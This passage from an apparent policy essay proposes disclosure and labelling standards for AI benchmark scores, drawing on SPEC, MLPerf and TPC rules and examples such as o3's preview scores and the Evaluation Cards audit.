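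SPEC requires vendors to recommend a performance method for a class of programs larger than its own benchmarks, and to document and support the method. The AI equivalent is for the developer to recommend the setting used in the evaluation for the same kind of work, in documentation that customers can find. If the documentation recommends medium effort for programming but the benchmark score comes from the highest setting with a special prompt, the report should state both.

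A complete disclosure for a hypothetical model could be as short as this: "We tried 24 configurations (four prompts, three effort settings and two scaffolds) on 50 practice tasks. We ran the best one five times on the 200 test tasks and report the mean. Our documentation recommends this effort setting and scaffold for software repair. We wrote the prompt ourselves and include it below. The prompt raised the score by 6 points on the test tasks and by 2 points on 150 tasks from another source."

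## Classing results by what was allowed and what others can obtain

A customer can reproduce a well-disclosed configuration only if the developer sells the model at those settings and shares the prompt and scaffold. Several of the best-known AI scores don't meet this condition. MLCommons labels similar cases in its MLPerf hardware benchmarks by assigning each result a division, which shows how much the submitter could change, and an availability category, which shows whether anyone else can get the system.

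### MLPerf's closed and open divisions

According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, submitters to the closed division have to use the same model as the reference implementation, the sample program that defines the benchmark. They can rewrite the program and choose the hardware and software. They can also store the model's parameters in a less precise number format, which usually makes the model faster, but they have to disclose this and still meet the accuracy target. On some benchmarks the target is 99% or 99.9% of a set accuracy.

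In the open division, submitters can retrain the model or use a different one, and MLCommons' *Submission Guidelines* set no accuracy requirement. If a submitter replaces a reference model of 70 billion parameters with one of 7 billion, the system might answer several times as many requests per second, although the hardware is no faster and the answers may be worse. MLCommons therefore publishes open and closed results in separate tables. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who compares results across the two divisions to identify every way in which the open result would not qualify as closed. AIwire (2025) reports that most of the activity in one 2025 round was in the stricter, closed division for data centres.

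MLPerf's closed division fixes the model so that it can measure the machine. A closed division for AI evaluations, which measure the model, would fix the scaffold, tools, number of attempts and budget. ARC Prize's common scaffold for ARC-AGI-3 is close to this, while the scaffold that uses OpenAI's own features belongs in an open division. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a third scaffold, PRO-LONG, which let the model execute code, and the model wrote its own maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the people it tested had no such tools.

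### Available, preview and research systems

MLPerf's three availability categories apply in both divisions. The table summarises them from a 2024 version of the submission rules, and MLCommons still uses them.

| Category | Condition | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The system has a price and at least one outside customer, and others can reasonably buy or rent it | Nothing further |
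| Preview | The submitter commits to resubmitting it as Available by the next round, or the first round after 140 days if that is later | The result becomes invalid if the submitter doesn't do this with equal or better performance, allowing for noise |
| Research, development or internal | The system meets neither of the other conditions | Its research components can't return as Available until the round after next, or for 221 days if that is longer |

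A product that customers can get only through "early access" approval does not count as Available. Available systems also need software that others can obtain. A Preview system can use private software to support substantially new hardware, but the submitter must identify the exact version, for example with a digest of the file. For the August 2024 round, insideHPC's *Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google Debut Chips in MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2024) listed AMD's MI300X as Available and its "Turin" processor as Preview.

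The waiting period for research systems is probably meant to stop vendors from bypassing the preview category. Without it, a vendor could call a nearly finished product "research" and publish a high score without committing to match it.

### SPEC's delivery dates and estimates

SPEC has no research category. A published CPU 2026 result is a declaration that others can obtain the same performance, so SPEC bars prototype, experimental and research methods. Its example of an unacceptable component is a compiler that has an internal code name, is unavailable to customers and often produces incorrect code.

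Vendors can still test products before they ship, but they have to give the planned availability dates. A result becomes non-compliant if a component misses SPEC's three-month deadline. It also becomes non-compliant if the final version is more than 1.75% slower, and the tester then has to publish a new result. For a product already on sale, SPEC only encourages a new result after a slowdown. Testers can use unfinished software if there is a commitment to include its performance features in the final product, and SPEC suggests a memo from the project leader as evidence.

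Other performance figures can appear only as estimates, with "est." or "estimated" beside each number rather than in a footnote. The word must be plainly visible on graphs. SPEC's example of an unacceptable graph is a poster three metres wide with small, light grey "est." marks on a dark grey background. SPEC doesn't allow estimates of energy use because power consumption varies too much between individual chips.

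SPEC uses "estimated" both for a simulation of a chip that doesn't exist and for a measurement on a prototype, though it encourages vendors to explain which they mean. AI reports should separate measured scores, including those from unreleased models, from scores extrapolated from smaller compute budgets.

### What happened to o3's scores

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. The best-known scores came from a preview version, and independent tests of the released model gave much lower ones.

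| Benchmark | Preview, December 2024 | Released model, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 100 semi-private tasks | 75.7% with 6 samples per task; 87.5% with 1,024 | 41% at low effort; 53% at medium; no reliable score at high |
| FrontierMath | 25.2% | About 10% |

The ARC-AGI figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The smaller preview run used 33.5 million tokens and the larger one 5.7 billion. Both used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra compute went to more attempts, not longer ones. Using roughly 170 times as many tokens raised the score by 11.8 points.

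The reported cost of the larger run has changed much more than its token count. ARC Prize at first gave no cost for its high-compute runs because OpenAI had not set a price (Willison, 2024, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*). The estimate later rose from about $3,000 per task to about $30,000 (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think*). ARC Prize now lists $4,560 per task, using the price of a later model, o3-pro, and $26 per task for the smaller run. Its costs for a separate set of 400 public tasks are still inconsistent, working out to about $600 per million tokens for the smaller run and $80 for the larger.

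The semi-private tasks stayed the same, but the system changed in several ways. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that it did not offer the preview's level of compute. *Nobody's Perfect* quotes ARC Prize as saying that every released compute tier was smaller than the version it had tested. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, and said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each change contributed to the drop from 75.7% to 53%. Finding out would require running the preview with the released model's compute, or training a version of the preview without the ARC-AGI tasks.

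At high effort, the released model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks, and 82% of those were right. The easier tasks tended to finish first, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the preview's scores, though it looks close to them. The score across all 100 tasks would be about 30% if the missing answers were counted as wrong and 93% if they were counted as right. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

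On FrontierMath, the test may have changed too. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* gives the December score as 25.2%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, published its own results on 18 April. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that the gap between the two results may have arisen because OpenAI used a stronger scaffold, more compute or an earlier set of 180 problems, where Epoch used 290.

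The different problems probably don't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 right answers. If the newer set contains all 45 of those problems, a model that solved them and none of the 110 additional problems would still score about 16%.

Compute is a more likely cause. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes OpenAI's Mark Chen, who said during the December livestream that o3 exceeded 25% internally "in aggressive test-time compute settings". The results OpenAI published that month also included a lower score, which matched Epoch's. Epoch's test also had a token limit, presumably about 100,000 when it tested o3. Epoch raised the limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly exceeding it, and it is now 1 million.

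OpenAI also had privileged access to the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. A report of the score should have disclosed this access, although it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the benchmark. Neither of o3's scores is comparable with current ones because, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

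OpenAI took 117 days to release o3 after announcing it. That would have been soon enough for an MLPerf preview, but the preview result would have become invalid because the released system did worse. SPEC's three-month limit expired on 20 March, so under its rules the result would have been non-compliant because of the release date alone.

### Four classes for AI results

The o3 preview did score 75.7% on ARC-AGI, so the result is valid, but it is not the score of the product. The classes proposed here therefore keep old scores and label them by what others can obtain.

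| Class | Label beside the score | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, at settings any customer can choose and with a scaffold others can get | "Released", with the model version and test date | New test if the developer weakens or removes the configuration within three months |
| Released model with a private scaffold | "Private scaffold" | Score in a public scaffold, in the same report |
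| Unreleased model or setting | "Unreleased", with the planned release date if there is one | New test within 30 days of release, with a link from the old result |
| Projection | "est." beside every number, with the method | Replacement by a measurement once someone can make one |

A result takes the class of its least available component, so a released model run at an unreleased effort level counts as unreleased. OpenAI reported such a result in September 2026, when it changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score on its internal version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, from 5.5% to 11.5%. According to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI said that the higher score reflected a reasoning level it did not sell for Sol, and that it was looking into restoring the lower score. The unavailable setting made the improvement from Sol to the newer GPT-6 Astra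 look smaller, but a result like this needs the "unreleased" label whichever model it favors.

A model that only approved partners can use would also count as unreleased, by analogy with MLPerf's rule on early access. The Llama 4 variant that Meta entered on the chatbot leaderboard would count as unreleased too.

Results obtained with a private scaffold need their own class because outsiders can still test the model without it. The developer's score with a public scaffold shows how much of the performance a customer gets without the private one. If the developer later publishes the private scaffold or sells it as part of a product, the result can move to the released class.

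For unreleased models, the new test should use the same version of the benchmark and, where possible, the same compute budget. If the released product can't use that much, the report should say so and give the score at the highest setting customers can buy. The 30-day deadline is realistic for an outside tester, since ARC Prize already promises that when it tests a model early, it will publish the results within 30 days of the model's public release.

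A report may need more than one label. The o3 preview's scores were measurements from an unreleased model, but their dollar costs were projections from other models' prices. Those costs should have had "est." beside them. AISI's 14-hour time horizon is also a projection, since it is longer than any task in the test.

These classes are used alongside the base and peak labels. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 belong in separate divisions, but both belong in the released class because developers can use OpenAI's features for preserving reasoning.

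### A proof from an unreleased model

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion, the speed of a fluid that starts at rest can grow without limit in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on it. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The model behind the proof was not available to the public, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

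OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) discloses that the group of agents that found the proof had about 10,000 working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem used roughly 130 billion output tokens. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

The result belongs in the unreleased class, but that label omits two important facts. OpenAI was still training the model and moved the agents to a newer version during the run, so no single version produced the proof. People also steered the work. After the agents solved a similar problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, people moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on to others.

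The last stage has a different status because OpenAI used a released model, GPT-6 Astra. The model took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in the formal language Lean. A report could label this stage "private scaffold" unless OpenAI publishes the set-up.

Any dollar figure needs "est." beside it. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. Neither calculation includes input tokens, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run.

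The run also doesn't show how often such a system would solve a problem of this difficulty, because OpenAI chose the problem during the run. It started on all the open Millennium Prize Problems and a few others, then concentrated its agents on the one that looked most promising, which is a sensible way to do mathematics.

The usual follow-up would not work because the proof is now public and a later model could have learned it. OpenAI would have to give the released version different unsolved problems, at a budget customers can buy, and report how many problems it tried. The report should also cover possible help from outside work. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the unpublished work of Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge on related equations, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products helped improve its models.

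### Results that no customer can reproduce

One objection to these classes is that they treat some of the most important results as second-rate. A customer can't rerun the Navier–Stokes search, but mathematicians can check the proof, and it is correct whether or not anyone can buy the model. This is a good reason to publish such results. The proof supports the claims that the theorem is true and that OpenAI's system found a proof once, but not a claim about what a customer's agents would achieve.

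A benchmark score from an unreleased model is harder to check, because others have only the tester's report, but it can still be valuable. The o3 preview showed that a language model could score far above GPT-4o's 5% on ARC-AGI-1, months before customers could get anything similar. OpenAI's later GPT-5.5 scored 95.0% on the same benchmark. The preview therefore indicated well where AI was heading, though it was a poor guide to the product OpenAI released in April. Governments and safety researchers need such early information, and a rule that banned it would do more harm than the confusion over o3 did.

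SPEC and MLCommons both allow results from systems that others can't yet obtain. SPEC allows estimates because chip designs take years and companies need to plan, and MLCommons gives research systems their own category. AI evaluators shouldn't copy MLPerf's waiting period, however, because testing a model again at release protects readers better than a delay. A wait of 221 days would have kept o3's released scores out of the main table until late July 2025, more than three months after customers could use the model.

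The duty to retest could discourage some developers from publishing early results, since a lower score at release would be embarrassing. But independent testers will usually measure a prominent model anyway, as ARC Prize and Epoch AI did with o3, so a developer gains little by avoiding the test.

A more serious weakness is that people drop the labels when they repeat a score. MLCommons requires anyone comparing results to state differences in division and category in the main text, table or figure that makes the comparison. AI developers should follow the same rule in charts and announcements. For the larger ARC-AGI run, the label could have been as short as "o3 preview, unreleased, 1,024 samples per task: 87.5%".

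## Filling in the disclosure record

Most AI scores in public databases lack even the simplest settings. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) audited 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, as recorded on 4 June 2026. They sorted the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and looked in each for the temperature and the maximum number of tokens the model could generate. For agent benchmarks, they also looked for the evaluation's limits and the steps of its set-up.

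At least one of these fields was missing from 96.5% of the combinations. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every agent result lacked both the limits and the steps. The database had results from both the developer and an outside tester for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, the developers' entries filled 0.0% of the basic fields and the outside testers' filled 16.6%.

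### What the audit counted

The results come from Every Eval Ever, a public database described in a 2026 paper of the same name by Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues. Volunteers fill it by copying results from leaderboards and papers and by converting the logs of common testing software. A blank field therefore means that the setting did not reach the database, though it may still appear in a footnote of the score's original source.

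Reading the documents by hand finds more disclosure. Almost a third of the sources that McFadyen and colleagues collected gave a token limit. The two surveys cover different sources, and a limit on a whole run differs from a limit on one response, but 96.5% is still probably too high as an estimate of how often publishers leave the settings out, though it is a fair measure of how often someone using the database can't find them.

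The comparison between developers and outsiders is weaker still, because it depends on labels for who ran each test. In July 2026, EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a list of open questions about the database format, still included a complaint that contributors applied these labels inconsistently. It also mentioned a proposed correction for scores taken from LLM Stats, a site that collects other people's results. A program that copies a developer's score from such a site may lose the settings, and the developer then appears to have disclosed nothing.

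The audit also reports that the median benchmark has 3 of the 28 documentation fields checked, or 10.7%. Most of the 28 fields are filled from descriptions that a language model compiles from each benchmark's papers and web pages, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had such a description. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, documentation was 93% complete for those with a description and 11% for those without. The median therefore mostly reflects how many benchmarks still lack a description, and is a poor measure of how well their creators documented them.

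Missing settings do the most harm when testers report different scores. The audit found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Some of these conflicts may come from mismatched benchmarks, since the program that matches benchmark names was right for only 77.4% of a sample. When the settings are blank, a reader can't tell whether scores differ because of a matching error or because the testers used different token limits.

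### What SPEC and TPC require

SPEC requires enough detail about results and configuration for others to reproduce a public result independently. For CPU 2026, the tester must supply the results page, the configuration file that controlled the run, an explanation of the tuning options, a description of the parts and procedures, and every choice that differs from the default. A result without a valid file explaining its options is marked "invalid".

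The explanation must let an interested technical reader make a preliminary judgment about using the option, and it must mention any effect on safety, accuracy or conformity with standards. SPEC's example describes an option that lets the compiler rearrange arithmetic, possibly into a different order from the one the programmer's parentheses indicate. For an AI agent, "context summary at 130,000 tokens" would similarly need an explanation that beyond that point the agent sees a summary of its earlier work and may lose details it needs.

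SPEC limits what testers have to disclose. If a computer's memory can be installed in only one way, the tester only has to report its size. If buyers can choose how it is installed, the tester also has to describe the choice, unless there is evidence that it does not affect performance. The tester is also responsible for settings that someone else made. In SPEC's example, a company's installation script makes 73 documented changes and 278 undocumented ones, 34 of which nobody remembers. Seventeen of the changes affect performance, including four of the forgotten ones, and the tester has to find all 17. The tester sensibly starts again from the software that customers receive. An AI company with an old internal scaffold could similarly run the test in a clean public one.

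TPC's results include a price, so its full disclosure report contains more commercial detail. For TPC-C, the report includes the code for the transactions, the database's table definitions and every adjustable setting changed from its default. It also includes response times, diagrams of the tested and priced systems, and an itemised price list. An executive summary at the front gives the performance, price and availability date. This layout would suit AI evaluations, since most readers need only the summary, while someone repeating the test needs the rest.

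The rule about defaults works less well for AI evaluations, because AI providers change their defaults. An AI record should give the value of each important setting, even when the tester left it at the default.

### What the AI templates ask

Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards both belong to the EvalEval Coalition. Every Eval Ever provides a common file format for results, and Evaluation Cards, the website built on the audit, checks which fields are filled. That check has expanded since the audit. The version described in the coalition's *All guides*, in use by August 2026, also covers reasoning. The table compares how the two projects cover inference compute.

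| Information | Every Eval Ever format, version 0.2.2 | Evaluation Cards audit, June 2026 | Evaluation Cards website, later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Temperature, top-p, top-k | Temperature | Any one of these |
| Reasoning | A yes-or-no field | Not checked | Any one of several fields, including effort and reasoning tokens |
| Limits | Tokens per response; limits for agents | The same | Any one of several token or message limits |
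| Attempts | Number of samples | Not checked | Checked |
| Tokens used | Optional, for each task | Not checked | Not on the list |
| Cost | As an additional detail | Not checked | Not on the list |

The newer check is much better for reasoning models. A result could pass the June check if it included a temperature and a token limit but not the effort setting, which can matter far more than either. In *About*, the website's introduction, the EvalEval Coalition now also asks developers for the reasoning budget, scaffold version, context handling and number of attempts.

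The new check still has gaps. If nothing in a record shows whether the model reasoned, the website leaves out the reasoning item, so a tester who doesn't mention reasoning isn't marked for omitting it. The check also counts a message limit as disclosing output length. An agent limited to 30 messages might write 500 tokens in each or 16,000, so readers can learn little about its compute from the limit.

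Neither the format nor the check requires tokens or cost to be reported. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that cost is hard to work out from the records and want future versions to make this easier. Cost matters because it can differ between setups with the same accuracy. In their analysis of CocoaBench, a test of general-purpose agents, GPT-5.4 was equally accurate in two scaffolds, Codex and OpenClaw, but was cheaper and on average faster in Codex.

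Other templates cover particular subjects, such as STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations in model reports. Reuel and colleagues classify it as a partial reporting framework and find that it does not define a format for data from individual runs, so a developer could use STREAM for the written report and Every Eval Ever for the data.

Both of the coalition's projects deliberately accept incomplete records. This is right for an archive, because requiring every field would exclude most existing results. But the publisher of a new score usually has the missing information in its own logs, so a publication rule can be strict about a few fields and more lenient about the others.

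### A record in three tiers

The proposed record has three tiers: fields required before anyone quotes the score, fields needed to repeat the test, and fields that help an auditor. The last column gives example entries for an invented model, Larch 2, on an invented software repair benchmark, PatchTest. The developer ran each of the 200 tasks three times, for a total of 600 runs.

The first tier has to appear with the score:

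| Field | Why it is there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | A name can refer to different models over time | Larch 2, version of 3 November 2026 |
| Availability | Readers need to know whether they can get the system | Released, public scaffold |
| Benchmark and tasks | Scores on subsets or old versions may not be comparable | PatchTest 1.2, all 200 tasks |
| Effort setting | It can change a score by tens of points | Medium (the default) |
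| Scaffold and tools | Tools can add more than a new model generation does | OpenPatch 3.1 with a command line and file editor |
| Budget, and share of runs that reached it | A score limited by the budget is a lower bound | 2 million tokens, input included; 8% |
| Attempts, feedback and scoring | The same answers can give very different scores | One submission per run, no feedback, average of three runs |
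| Average tokens and cost per run | Readers can see what the score took to achieve | 1.015 million tokens; $0.61 |
| Score and error range | Small differences may be due to chance | 54.0%, standard error 3.1 points |
| Base or peak | Tuned scores may not apply to ordinary use | Base |
| Tester and test date | Testers may have an interest, and defaults change | The developer, 10 November 2026 |

The second tier can go in an appendix or a linked file:

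| Field | Why it is there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider or serving software | The same model can give different outputs on different services | The developer's own interface |
| Sampling settings | They affect the answers and how much they vary | Temperature 1, no cut-offs |
| Limit per response | It can cut off reasoning before the run's budget does | 32,000 tokens |
| Prompts | Hints or instructions may change the result | Full text in a linked file |
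| Exact scaffold code and environment | Both can change while their labels stay the same | Commit and digest in the linked file |
| Context handling | It determines what the agent can still see | Older text summarised above 150,000 tokens |
| Stopping rules | They determine which runs end early | Submission, token budget or 3 hours |
| Task identifiers | The same recipe can select different tasks later | List in the linked file |
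| Grader | A changed grader can change the score | PatchTest's own tests, version 1.2 |
| Average tokens by type | Others can recalculate the cost | 90,000 new input, 900,000 cached input, 25,000 output |
| Prices and their date | Prices change | $2, $0.20 and $10 per million tokens, 10 November 2026 |
| Treatment of failures | Excluding failures can raise the score | Unfinished runs and refusals count as wrong |

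The third tier can be partly confidential:

| Field | Why it is there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of every run | An auditor can recalculate the score and its error | 324 solved, 216 wrong, 48 out of tokens, 12 refused |
| Complete trajectories | They can reveal copied solutions and technical faults | Kept by the developer, digest published |
| Provider's usage records | They support the token totals | Kept with the trajectories |
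| Discarded runs | Selective repeats can raise a score | 7 after equipment failures, 3.1 million tokens |
| Configurations tried | Choosing the best of many rewards luck | 1, fixed before the first run |
| Training on related material | Familiar tasks may be easier | Public code from 9 of the benchmark's 20 projects |

The first tier fits in a caption: "Larch 2 (3 November release, medium effort, OpenPatch 3.1 with command line and file editor) scored 54.0% (standard error 3.1) on all 200 tasks of PatchTest 1.2. This is a base score, with three runs per task and one submission per run without feedback. The average run used 1.015 million tokens and cost $0.61. The limit was 2 million tokens, which 8% of runs reached. The developer ran the test on 10 November 2026."

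A reader can already tell from these fields that a larger token budget alone could have raised the score in these runs to at most 62%. The score would have reached 62% if every run that hit the limit had gone on to succeed, and more tokens would not have changed the other runs because they had already ended. With the second tier, a buyer whose provider doesn't discount cached input can also work out that the same run would cost $2.23 instead of $0.61.

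Temperature is in the second tier, although the Evaluation Cards audit treated it as one of two basic fields. Testers can't set it on some reasoning models, and it made little clear difference in Mirzaei's tests. Effort settings and tools have changed scores much more, so they are a better use of the limited space beside the score.

Complete outputs and task identifiers can help explain why two scores disagree in cases where the average scores cannot. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a testing system from Stanford University, and compared their results with the official ones, answer by answer. On one reasoning benchmark, the official records for Pythia, an open model, contained only empty answers, which had scored zero. The new run produced answers that scored low but above zero. On another benchmark, the old and new runs followed the same procedure but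 used different examples, because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows.

### Recent launch announcements against the first tier

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra discloses the changes to the test software's settings, as SPEC's rule on non-default choices would require. But it describes the ARC-AGI-3 score only as the highest at any reasoning setting, without saying which one, and the results table omits the cost.

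The GPT-5.5 announcement does better on effort and tools, since it identifies both. Its note about the research environment also helps with the availability field. The cost is missing here too. A customer can look up the price per token but can't calculate the price of a task without knowing how many tokens it used.

Google disclosed which tools Gemini 3 used on SWE-bench Verified and that its score was an average over ten trials, so readers know the score was not the best of ten attempts.

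Each company already publishes some of these fields for some benchmarks, but the information is scattered among tables, notes and other organisations' reports. The cost per task is the field most clearly missing from OpenAI's tables, and OpenAI could add it using usage data from runs it has already completed.

### Fields that software can fill in

SPEC requires testers to use a program called sysinfo, which examines the tested machine and records its configuration. Testers can correct the description in the results file afterwards but may not edit anything below a marked line. AI testing software could work the same way, because it already controls the run and stores most of the settings.

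Every Eval Ever has converters for three common testing programs: HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed. From an Inspect log, the converter extracts the software versions, sampling settings, prompt template, tools, limits and retry settings. For each task it can also extract the token use, the time taken, any errors and the reason the run stopped. A program can use the stop reasons to calculate the share of runs that reached the budget.

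A log can identify the model more precisely than the tester did. In one of the converter's examples, the tester requested "gpt-4o-mini", and the log of the model's output recorded the dated version, "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18". The HELM converter likewise collects sampling settings, token limits and the number of answers per question. The lm-evaluation-harness converter takes settings from the results files, but includes individual answers only if the tester saved them and asks the converter to include them.

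Some testing systems also store the financial limits. METR's *Eval Set Config Reference*, which documents its system for running evaluations, includes limits on the working time and cost of each sample and a cap on spending for a whole set of evaluations. When a set reaches the cap, the system cancels the unfinished work without scoring it and keeps the completed results. This is a sensible way to control spending, but a score based on those results could favour tasks that finish quickly. The record should therefore include the number of cancelled tasks, which the software can supply.

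Automatic cost figures also need a source. METR's system uses the cost Inspect reports if there is one, and reference prices otherwise. Two testers with identical token counts could therefore report different costs, so the software should save the prices it used along with the total.

In the first tier, software can fill in the model version, tools, limits, attempts, tokens and date, and calculate the error range. It can also record the effort setting if the tester chose one. Otherwise the log may contain no value, and someone has to look up which default the provider was using on the day of the test. People also have to state whether customers can get the system and whether the score is base or peak. In the third tier, only the developer can describe the training data, and the number of configurations tried is reliable only if the software also saved abandoned runs.

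### Workload, trade secrets and leaked tests

Reuel and colleagues note that filling in new checklists by hand duplicates work already done for system cards, and that developers have not widely adopted this kind of documentation in the past. These are reasons to generate the record from logs and keep the compulsory part short. A company that uses one base setting for a whole suite of benchmarks can also fill in most fields once and reuse the entries for each benchmark.

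If a record leaves fields out, other researchers may be unable to tell whether an old score is comparable with theirs, and may have to pay to run the test again. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that repeating the evaluations in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding failed attempts and the higher cost of evaluating agents. A small academic team might reasonably skip parts of the third tier, but it still needs the first tier to interpret its own results.

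Trade secrets are a stronger objection, though mainly to the second and third tiers. A company may have spent months developing its prompts and scaffold, and publishing them would help its competitors. The first tier instead requires the effort setting, tools, token use and cost, most of which a customer running the same released system would see. OpenAI has even published how many output tokens its unreleased model used on the Navier–Stokes problem, so a token count need not reveal how a model works.

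SPEC's rule on tuning options offers a compromise for private scaffolds. A vendor must explain what an option does and what risks it carries, but need not publish the compiler's source code. An AI developer could write that its scaffold "runs three attempts in parallel and submits the one that passes the most of the agent's own tests", and publish a digest of the code. Readers then know where the extra compute went, and the developer can later show a reviewer that the code is the same. The description will not expose a hidden optimization, as the Intel compiler case illustrates, so the score also needs the "private scaffold" label and a companion score from a public scaffold.

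Test leakage is a good reason to withhold trajectories, because they often contain the questions and correct answers, and a future model may train on them if they are public. Trajectories from tests of hacking or biology may also contain dangerous instructions. None of the first-tier fields reveals a task, and most second-tier fields are also safe to publish, except for prompts that quote the questions.

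Every Eval Ever's format makes it easier to separate the public and private parts. The main file holds the settings and overall scores, and an optional companion file holds the individual answers. The main file can include the companion file's digest and row count. A tester could publish the main file and give the companion only to the benchmark's owner or an auditor, who could use the digest to check that the companion hadn't changed since the main file was published. The digest should cover the whole file rather than each answer separately, because someone could work out a short answer such as "204" from its own digest by trying every number.

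## Having results checked and corrected

The tester writes the disclosure record, so readers need a way to check it. In the database that Reuel and colleagues audited, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. The real share is probably lower because the database is incomplete, but most AI scores still seem to lack confirmation from a second party. The hardware consortia all have procedures for checking results. TPC relies first on a paid auditor, SPEC on the tester's honesty, and MLPerf on the tester's competitors.

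### TPC's auditor and 60-day review

TPC requires a certified auditor to vouch for every result on its main class of benchmarks, which includes TPC-C, before the result is published. Under the policies of TPC (2024), a new auditor normally has to score at least 85% in an exam, work alongside an experienced auditor and win a vote of TPC's members. A company that wants to publish a result picks an auditor from TPC's list, negotiates the fee and pays it directly.

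The auditor checks the system's components and prices against the benchmark's rules, then checks the test method and the output of each run. The audit focuses on the method, so the auditor doesn't have to verify every fact the company supplies. A company that has automated its tests and changed little since its last audit may get a lighter audit. A score far above earlier results is a reason for a more thorough audit, and the same rule would be sensible for AI scores.

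The company files its full report, including the auditor's letter, on the day it announces the result. TPC charges members $1,250 per result and non-members $2,500, on top of the auditor's fee. For 60 days after the filing, any member can object that the result breaks a particular clause. TPC's technical board examines the objection, and the members vote. The company can advertise the result in the meantime. Withdrawing the result does not stop the review, so a company can't publicise a result that breaks the rules for a few weeks and then withdraw it to avoid a ruling.

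After the 60 days, members can reopen a result only for fraud, serious violations, or problems with pricing or availability. TPC argues that results soon lose their relevance to the market, so its members should spend their time on new ones. This rule would suit AI scores badly, because evidence may emerge a year later that a model trained on the test questions, and researchers go on using old scores to estimate trends.

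TPC has a separate rule for companies that test another vendor's product without permission. The result stays unpublished for 60 days, during which members can object that the tester did not make a diligent effort to get the best performance. AI developers often publish rivals' scores next to their own, and a similar rule would let a rival object before publication if its model was run at a low effort setting. Sixty days is too long for a launch announcement, but a few days would be enough to spot a wrong setting.

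### SPEC's peer review

SPEC's CPU 2026 rules explicitly assume that the tester is honest. SPEC has no independent auditors for these benchmarks, and vendors can publish compliant results without review. To get a result onto SPEC's website, they submit it to a committee of members, which typically reviews each batch for two weeks. Under SPEC's (2024) procedures, the chair assigns each result at least one main reviewer, who should not work for a vendor whose technology affects the result. For example, an Intel engineer should not lead the review of a server with an Intel processor.

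SPEC's examples of problems that a review might raise include a misspelling of "Fortran", a release date that conflicts with other results, and tuning that the vendor may not support. A careful reader can find all of these by reading the submission. A reviewer without access to the machine is much less likely to notice a false timing or an optimization hidden inside a compiler. SPEC gives no warranty that the results it publishes are accurate.

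A vendor that disagrees with the committee can appeal to a steering committee and then to SPEC's board. Until the review ends, other members should not use any new optimization technique they learned from the result. AI developers may be more willing to show reviewers a private scaffold if their competitors have to accept a similar restriction.

For results published elsewhere, SPEC relies on its members' right to demand the raw file within ten working days. Any member can then ask the committee to review the file. This takes SPEC little work because it examines only the results that somebody doubts, but a misleading result can go unnoticed if no competitor cares about it.

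### MLPerf's review by competitors

Companies submit MLPerf results in rounds and review one another's entries before publication. Under the May 2024 version of MLPerf's rules, submitters receive a summary of the results half an hour after the submission deadline and have a week to file objections. The review committee spends the following week deciding on them, and submitters then correct or withdraw their entries. MLPerf publishes the results 26 days after the deadline.

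Each submitting company has one vote on the committee, even on its own entry. MLPerf describes this as a balance of interests, since the company's competitors vote too. The committee can waive a fault that changes performance by less than 2%, on the understanding that the company will fix it next time.

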